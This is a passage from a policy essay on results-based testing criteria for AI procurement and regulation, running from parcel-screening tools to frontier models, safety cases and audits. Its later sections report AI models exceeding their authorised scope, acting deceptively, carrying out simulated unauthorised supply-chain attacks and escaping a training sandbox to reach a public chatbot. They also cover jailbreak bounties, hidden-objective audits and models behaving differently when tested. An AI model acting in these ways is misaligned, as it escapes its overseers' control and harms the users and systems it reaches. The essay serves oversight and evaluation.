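where p is the miss rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parcels from n. With 628 parcels and p = 0.001, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 misses are 0.533, 0.335 and 0.105. They add up to about 0.974, so the buyer rejects this tool less than 3 per cent of the time.

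| Misses allowed | Parcels with a listed item | Chance of accepting a tool that misses 1% | Chance of rejecting a tool that misses 0.5% | Chance of rejecting a tool that misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 68% | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 61% | 3% |

A supplier whose tool is only twice as good as required will probably fail all three tests. To cut its risk of failing to 5 per cent as well, the parties would need to test about 3,140 parcels and allow 22 misses.

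If each test parcel costs $40 to pack and scan, the 628-parcel test costs about $25,000, or $13,000 more than the 299-parcel test. For the supplier whose tool misses 1 in 1,000, the longer test reduces the chance of rejection by 23 percentage points, so it is worth paying for if rejection would cost that supplier more than about $57,000.

The buyer could therefore pay for 299 parcels and let each bidder buy a longer test. The buyer's risk is the same in every row, so it has no reason to object, and suppliers who are confident in their tools have a reason to pay. But small companies may not have the money. Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* (2026) reports that Greg Barbaccia, the US government's chief information officer, suspects agencies shut out new suppliers by demanding certifications and a business history. An expensive trial could do the same, so a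 buyer who wants new bidders may do better to pay for the whole test.

### Where US policy asks for tests

The federal text closest to these clauses is M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It "strongly" encourages agencies to base AI purchases on performance. An agency can describe the outcome it wants, agree with the vendor on a plan for measuring it, and tie payments to the measurements.

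Some of the memorandum is mandatory. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and vendors must provide the access and time this takes. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to this data, which should be as similar as possible to the data the system will receive in use. Such data is effectively a certification set, though the memorandum does not call it that. An agency may let the vendor run the test instead, but must then watch the test closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

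Under Vought's memorandum, each agency decides what result to require. The memorandum sets no failure rate, confidence level or number of trials, and it only encourages agencies to set performance standards for new versions. An official could ask for an "accurate" system, test it on 50 secret examples and still comply fully with the memorandum.

General federal purchasing rules have favored performance requirements for years. Part 11 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation required agencies to prefer performance-oriented documents to detailed designs, according to the Defense Standardization Program's 2009 guide. Another part required performance-based service contracts to include measurable standards and a method of assessing the contractor against them. The government is now rewriting the regulation, and agencies are applying the new text before formal rulemaking. The Department of Commerce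 (2025), for example, told its contracting officers to use revised language for all 53 parts from 15 January 2026.

Practice seems to lag behind the rules. In his priorities for 2026, Barbaccia complained that technical purchasing still relied too heavily on long narrative descriptions of what an agency wants, which he said caused ambiguity and delay.

M-25-22 does not cover national security systems, for which the military has its own rules. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires testing to show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and new testing after changes, including those that come from machine learning. A December 2024 Department of Defense manual adds procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, in which ordinary military users, rather than the developer's engineers, operate the system. Both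 documents call for evidence of results but let each programme decide how often its system may fail.

### Where US policy falls back on documents

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December 2025 as M-26-04, carries out an order by President Trump on what the order calls "woke AI". It sets two principles for any language model that an agency buys. The model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool.

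These principles mostly describe results, but the checks are mostly documents. Agencies must ask the vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about training, hidden instructions and the vendor's own tests for bias. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. He doesn't set a limit on untruthful answers or require an agency to ask the model any questions before buying it.

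Part of the neutrality principle concerns intent rather than results. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements into a model's outputs. An agency could measure whether a model favours one party, but the measurement would not show whether anyone intended it, so documents and interviews are better evidence.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should amend those contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. The remedies are stronger than the checks, since agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

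An agency rarely needs a general test for truthfulness, so the lack of one would be a weak defence of the memorandum. If an agency is buying a chatbot to answer questions about tax forms, its staff can write several hundred questions with known answers, keep them secret, and set a limit on wrong answers. Vought's memorandum allows this, and says that truthfulness matters more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

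The Pentagon has followed the same pattern. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that the department sent to its buyers on 20 October. One helps buyers choose which transparency requirements to impose, another lists the documents vendors should supply, and the third provides contract wording. Buyers may adapt all three to the risk of the purchase, so a programme could add a test with a pass mark.

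### How one clause lost its required result

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of much of the federal government. Its June 2026 draft clause required language models to be truthful and free of "ideological dogmas". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final version, issued on 28 September, requires contractors only to "use reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

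Under the draft, a false answer could itself have been a breach, but under the final clause the agency would have to show that the contractor did not try hard enough, which depends on how the contractor designed and trained the model. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, welcomed the change, telling Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it showed how unworkable the old requirement was "both technically and contractually".

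After the change, the government may still run automated assessments for truthfulness, bias, safety and other factors, and may suspend use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must also supply documents and test methods on request. The clause provides for tests but sets no pass mark, so a contractor cannot know in advance which score would lead to suspension. This is the reverse of the gap in the United Nations rules. An agency could fix it by setting a pass mark in its own order.

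GSA also kept one design requirement. If a system works in several steps, such as searching for documents before it answers, users must be able to see a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* points out that the requirement does not cover explaining the model's internal reasoning. This limit is sensible because a supplier often could not provide such an explanation.

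### Did performance requirements reach contracts in the 1990s?

The Pentagon's 1994 reform offers some evidence on whether a policy like M-25-22 is followed in actual purchases. Four years later, the Department of Defense asked a contractor, Litton/PRC, whether officials were writing performance requirements, whether contracts included them, and whether they were working.

Litton/PRC's *Performance Requirements Study* (1999) examined 25 solicitations the department advertised between 15 and 26 June 1998, for purchases including a bird control device, pager services and a deployable aircraft hangar. Of these, 22 described the product or service in performance terms, and only three cited any military specification. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the announcements to follow the new policy but the detailed documents behind them to follow the old one.

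Officials had clearly changed how they wrote, but a sample of 25 documents is too small to measure precisely how much. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 69 to 97 per cent. The researchers left out pure research, where nobody would prescribe a method, and dropped some solicitations because they could not obtain crucial sections such as the statement of work. They also had no sample from before 1994 for comparison.

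Litton/PRC's other answers are weaker. It inferred from the solicitations that performance requirements were reaching contracts, but did not examine the contracts. Its only evidence on whether the requirements worked was anecdotes about particular programmes, and too little time had passed to judge most of the purchases it studied.

The main gap for buyers of learned systems is that the researchers recorded whether a solicitation left the method to the supplier, but not whether it included a check for each requirement. A solicitation that required only an "accurate" system might have counted as a success.

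### When the product or its surroundings change

Customs officers test one version of the parcel tool on their own scanners with the parcels people send that year. If any of these changes, the result can become out of date.

The tool can get worse without any change to its software. Suppose it misses 0.5 per cent of the listed items in its acceptance test, but would miss 10 per cent of a new kind of battery. If that battery comes to make up a tenth of listed items, the overall miss rate rises to

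0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

and the tool no longer meets the contract. Engineers call this drift. The customs service may not notice it, because officers do not open the parcels the tool clears.

The monthly check in clause 3 is meant to catch this. A tool that misses 1 in 1,000 would miss three or more of the 100 test parcels in about one month in 6,600, so false alarms are rare. A tool that had come to miss 5 per cent would trigger the clause in 88 per cent of months. One that misses 1.45 per cent would usually pass in any single month, so staff should also add up the results over the year. They must also keep packing new kinds of item into the test parcels, or the check will not detect drift like that in the example.

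The contract can match other events to the retesting they call for:

| Event | Retesting |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the network or replaces it | Full acceptance test |
| The buyer installs a new model of scanner | Full test on images from that scanner |
| The government adds an item to the list | Test on parcels that contain the new item |
| The mix of parcels shifts by more than an agreed amount | Test on the kinds that have become more common |
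| The supplier changes only the screen layout | A short check that the tool still gives the same answers |

A full test each month would take about 7,500 parcels a year and cost $300,000. The buyer can save most of this by storing the X-ray images and running each new version on them, as long as the scanners stay the same. But if the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives the images during the test. GSA's clause prohibits contractors from training on government data without permission, which gives an agency a legal remedy but does not keep the images secret.

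### Approving updates before they exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical software. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but it may want to retrain a network several times a year. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without applying again.

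In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for three parts in such a plan: a description of the intended changes; the methods for collecting data, retraining the network, testing each new version and delivering it to users, including the results a version must achieve before release; and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. Advance approval does not cover changes outside the plan or versions that fail its tests.

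The FDA had already accepted a plan of this kind in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The agency's 2021 action plan for AI software noted that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan to cover later modifications.

Software that guides nurses through heart ultrasound scans can be tested by whether the images are usable. In a trial that Narang and colleagues published in 2021, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used such software to scan 240 patients. In 98.8 per cent of the patients, the images were good enough for specialists to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. Retraining may change the instructions the software gives a nurse, but a tester can still count how many patients have usable images.

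The customs service could adapt the idea by approving in advance any retraining on new images from the same scanners, provided that each version passes clause 1 and, within an agreed margin, misses no more items than the version the service originally accepted. Comparing every update with the original prevents small losses from adding up. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether its new version has passed, but the customs service can and should run the tests itself, because the supplier wants to release the update.

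### Hosted models that change without notice

A customs service that runs the tool on its own computers can refuse an update, but a buyer who uses a model over the internet may not know that it has been updated. An update can change a model's performance a lot. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84 to 51 per cent.

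GSA's clause handles this mainly by requiring notice. A contractor must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the model's developer is retiring it, the contractor has five business days to pass on the news. FedScoop reports a separate seven-calendar-day limit for telling the government about a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less truthful.

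Thirty days is enough to run a stored set of test images only if the buyer can use the new version before the switch, so a contract should guarantee early access. The seven-day rule depends on measurement, because a contractor can report that a model has become less truthful only if someone has measured the change. Many contractors build products on another company's model. GSA holds them responsible even when they don't control that model, so they need matching promises from its maker.

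A buyer can watch for unannounced changes by sending the tool the same few hundred images every day. If the tool normally gives the same decision for the same image, a cluster of different decisions suggests that the supplier has changed it. The buyer then has to run the acceptance test to learn whether the tool has got better or worse. The daily check will miss an update that affects only images outside the set.

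Vought's M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that a new version either meet performance standards before deployment or be replaced by the previous one. A contract should provide for both testing before deployment and a return to the previous version, as OpenAI's experience shows. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users excessively, which none of the tests that decided the release had measured.

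A buyer can return to the old version only while it still exists, so the buyer should require the supplier to keep the last accepted version running until its replacement has passed, or until the buyer has had time to find another product. Removing a failed system can also be expensive, and GSA caps a contractor's liability for that cost at 25 per cent of the affected order. If an agency terminates a $400,000 order because the contractor defaulted, and removing the system costs $150,000, the agency can recover at most $100,000 of the removal cost.

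## Outcome criteria for general-purpose AI models

The customs service could write its contract because it knew what the tool was for. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single purpose. With the same weights, it can draft letters, repair code, explain chemistry and operate other software for hours at a time. A buyer can still write a contract for one of these jobs, but the model's developer, and any authority that oversees the developer, has to judge the model across all its uses.

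Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so it has no operational design domain and no distribution of conditions from which to calculate an overall failure rate. Whether an answer does harm also depends on who reads it. An explanation of how viruses enter cells may help a thousand students and one person who wants to start an epidemic, and the transcripts could look the same. Finally, testers can crash a simulated aircraft as often as necessary, but they cannot wait for an epidemic to find out whether a model contributes to one.

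Verifiers therefore measure something that comes before the harm. For deliberate misuse, a rough formula shows where they can intervene:

expected harm = attempts × P(model helps) × P(help makes the attempt succeed) × damage

The second factor is close to zero if safeguards block the model's help, and the third is close to zero if the help is useless. The formula leaves out harm that a model causes without anyone intending it, which needs its own criterion.

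| Criterion | Required result | What the verifier measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model cannot give meaningful help with a named dangerous task | How much better people do with the model than without it |
| Behaviour | The model does not misbehave in defined situations | The share of runs in which it does |
| Safeguards | The protections withstand attack for a stated effort | The time skilled attackers need to break them |

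### Capability: a trial with 153 beginners

AI models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) examined whether the models' knowledge helps a beginner do the practical work involved in making a virus.

One study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked without guidance. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

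Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A verifier relying on the written tests would probably have expected the models to help much more.

The result is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models raising a success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

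Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

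A regulator who wanted proof that a model gives little help would have to state how much help is too much. Suppose the limit is a success rate 1.5 times the rate without AI. If the model made no difference, and 6.6 per cent of beginners succeeded with or without it, a trial would need roughly 2,100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the model was within the limit. That is about 14 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

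Even a large trial would soon be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while Hong and colleagues were running their trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Participants had particular trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences. A later model that fixed this weakness could change the result considerably. People are also getting better at using AI, and developers are connecting models to specialised biology tools. The researchers warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

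A capability result therefore applies to particular models, tools and users. Developers cannot run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release, but occasional trials could show how far to trust the written tests they do run. The trial also did not test safeguards, because the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

### Behaviour: GPT-6.1 Astra

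OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for long tasks with little supervision, in October 2026. It dropped the plan after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than the earlier model.

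OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of a behavioural criterion, so such criteria can have real consequences. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and outsiders can't check its decision. The accounts in Mint, NDTV Profit and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* don't give a pass mark, a number of trials or a failure rate, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

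The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra for a similar fault. Mint reported that, in simulations, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. A regulator could turn such a test into a requirement by setting a maximum rate for these attacks and keeping the scenarios secret.

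An outcome criterion would also need a limit on excessive caution. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, and Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within its permitted scope. A model that asked permission before every action would never exceed its authority, but few people would use it. The customs service faced the same problem with a tool that could avoid misses by flagging every parcel.

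The unit of measurement also matters more for long tasks. A model that oversteps once in 1,000 actions will do so in about 1 per cent of 10-action tasks and 39 per cent of 500-action tasks. A developer that tested only short tasks could honestly report a low failure rate for a model that often oversteps in long ones.

Testers can also choose the wrong situations to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that employees using a long-running model had encountered failures that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Its list of test situations grows after incidents, much as the list of crash scenarios for automated cars does. A model may also behave differently in tests it recognises than in use.

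### Safeguards: paying people to break them

A developer can test safeguards by paying outsiders to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a system of classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer all ten of the test's forbidden questions in detail. In an estimated 3,000 hours of work, 183 people found none.

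That version also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive one and opened it to the public for several days in February 2025. This time, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Four got past all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had changed, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but the earlier one could not show that the new version would resist jailbreaks.

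If testers attack a safeguard for 3,000 hours without success, the rule of three supports a claim of fewer than one success per 1,000 hours. But ten criminals working full time would put in 3,000 hours in under two months, and once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it until the developer blocks it. A safeguard criterion should therefore specify the attackers' skill as well as their hours, and how quickly the developer must repair a breach.

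Bypassing a model's safeguards can take little effort. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second. This is a large improvement, but 7 hours is still only a working day. These times apply only while the developer runs the model, because someone who obtained the weights could run them without the developer's filters.

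OpenAI now tests containment in the same way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet from the closed systems where it trains new models. The attackers therefore improve along with the models those systems are meant to contain. But OpenAI has to trust that the attacking models are using their full abilities.

### Regulatory markets

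In most of these examples, a developer chose the required result and decided whether it had succeeded. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes separating those roles. A government would set the outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them, each using its own methods. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government could suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

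The attraction is that officials don't have to keep up with the technology. They decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, and specialists translate that decision into technical requirements. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), emphasised that competition would draw money and talent into inventing better ways to regulate.

Competition could also reward lenient regulators, because the companies they regulate choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, since the banks that issued securities paid for the ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. New Zealand's private building certifiers faced similar pressure. AI regulators could depend even more on their customers, because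 only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to counter this by checking outcomes. This is plausible for one of their examples, in which a government sets thresholds for consumers' access to credit, because officials can count loans every year. It is much less plausible for disasters. Suppose a lax regulator supervises five developers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster in any year. The regulator has a 78 per cent chance of getting through five years without a disaster. A strict regulator that reduced the risk tenfold would have a 98 per cent chance. If no disaster happened under either regulator, officials could not tell from their records which one was strict.

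A government could instead test the regulators by submitting models with planted faults and counting how many each regulator finds, as the customs service does with its test parcels. Anthropic published a small experiment of this kind in March 2025, in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that its researchers had trained into a model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not. Such tests would measure how well regulators find the faults that officials had thought of. This is less than Hadfield and Clark want, but it would expose an incompetent regulator.

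### How California's bill lost its outcomes

California came close to trying part of this idea with Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813. The March 2025 version would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models civil immunity for harms those models caused, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Later versions dropped the immunity.

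By June 2026, the bill provided for a state commission with two tiers of standards. *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the upper tier was for systems that exceeded the legal minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" in safety, efficacy, reliability and security. Specialist auditors called independent verification organisations would check whether systems met this standard. The investment firm Omidyar Network supported the bill in terms close to Hadfield and Clark's: the state would set the outcomes and accredited experts would verify them.

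The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. In July, the committee proposed redefining the lower tier partly by how a company designs its internal controls. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both tiers. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill.

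An earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as one that assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced this with an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the revised version on 9 September.

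| Version | What the private body would assess | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Whether a model qualified for certification | Civil immunity |
| June 2026 | Legal compliance, or "demonstrable outcomes" beyond it | No liability solely for missing a standard |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Internal controls, processes or systems | Courts may consider an audit, but it does not settle a case |

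California kept the private assessors but removed the outcomes they were to verify. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by the start of 2028 for designating assessors. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Hiring an assessor is voluntary, and assessors may charge the companies they assess as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

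An audit of controls can still involve testing. If a developer's control is a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, an auditor can attack the filter and measure how often it fails. But the auditor also needs a maximum acceptable failure rate, and the Act doesn't set one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models) mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so an auditor may end up checking a company against limits that the company chose.

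The Business Software Alliance argues that the state is designating auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine, and that the Act lacks criteria for judging whether an applicant's methods are sound. The objection is fair, but the alliance's preferred alternatives, risk management programmes and impact assessments, would rely even more on companies' own judgement.

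### Audits in Illinois and proposals in Washington

Illinois legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 315, in May 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether they have substantially complied with the law and to assess their internal controls. Like the California Act, it regulates the developer's conduct and sets no maximum level of risk. The bill does require some reporting of results, since developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

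The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, goes somewhat further. Licensed auditors would check developers' compliance twice a year and also assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. They could therefore object to the limits a company sets as well as to breaches of them.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to a results-based rule. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed to meet "high standards of safety". Someone still has to write those standards, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives an idea of how much work that would take for biological weapons alone.

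### Europe's requirements and its missing standards

The EU AI Act states required results in broad terms. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the risk that remains after safety measures must be acceptable. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. A developer that follows a standard the European Commission has formally recognised is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement.

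This division of labour is well established for products such as lifts and toys, but the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the AI standards. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management, or how a developer should organise its work. Committees can agree on good organisation sooner than on how many errors a hiring system may make, partly because the acceptable number differs between uses.

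Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and can use a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance until standards exist. Each developer following the code defines measurable levels of risk and explains which it considers acceptable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices align with the code and with California's law. Europe therefore requires a results-based criterion for these models, but largely lets developers decide its content, subject to review by the Commission's AI Office.

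### Can safety cases fill the gap?

If nobody can write a single criterion for a general-purpose model, a developer could instead make a safety case, arguing from all the available evidence that the model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that developers do this for decisions about both developing and deploying a model. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), wrote that a developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it can be trusted to behave well. These arguments correspond closely to the capability, safeguard and behaviour criteria. A safety case could combine them, for example by relying on safeguards where a laboratory trial was inconclusive.

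OpenAI endorsed the idea on 28 September 2026, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage.

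Most of the September guidelines prescribe methods. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as reviewing training data, keeping unalterable records of agents' actions, and attacking the company's own containment systems to find weaknesses. The guidelines apply only to training by reinforcement learning, so they don't cover what happens when employees or customers use the model.

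Some of these measures could become results-based criteria. OpenAI recommends monitoring that automatically pauses a run before a misbehaving model does harm. Mint reports that when an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A verifier could stage 60 escapes of different kinds and require the system to stop each one within, say, 20 minutes. If it stopped all 60, the rule of three would support a claim that it stops at least 95 per cent of escapes like those staged.

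Researchers outside the companies are still debating what a frontier safety case should be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), from the University of York, draws on the use of safety cases in older safety-critical industries. It defines a safety case as one that shows a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A nuclear power station already has such a context, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to create one by restricting who may use the model, with which tools and for which tasks, and then enforce those restrictions.

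A safety case also cannot define "acceptably safe". If a developer writes the case, chooses the limit and judges the argument, the regulator receives only a well-organised account of the developer's opinion. A safety case can work as a results-based check only if a public authority sets at least some of the limits and someone other than the developer searches for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail).

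The case would also need to state when it expires. For example, a developer might cite the trial by Hong and colleagues as evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help. In the same document, the developer should then commit to providing new evidence when it releases a stronger model or connects the old one to a tool that corrects DNA sequences.
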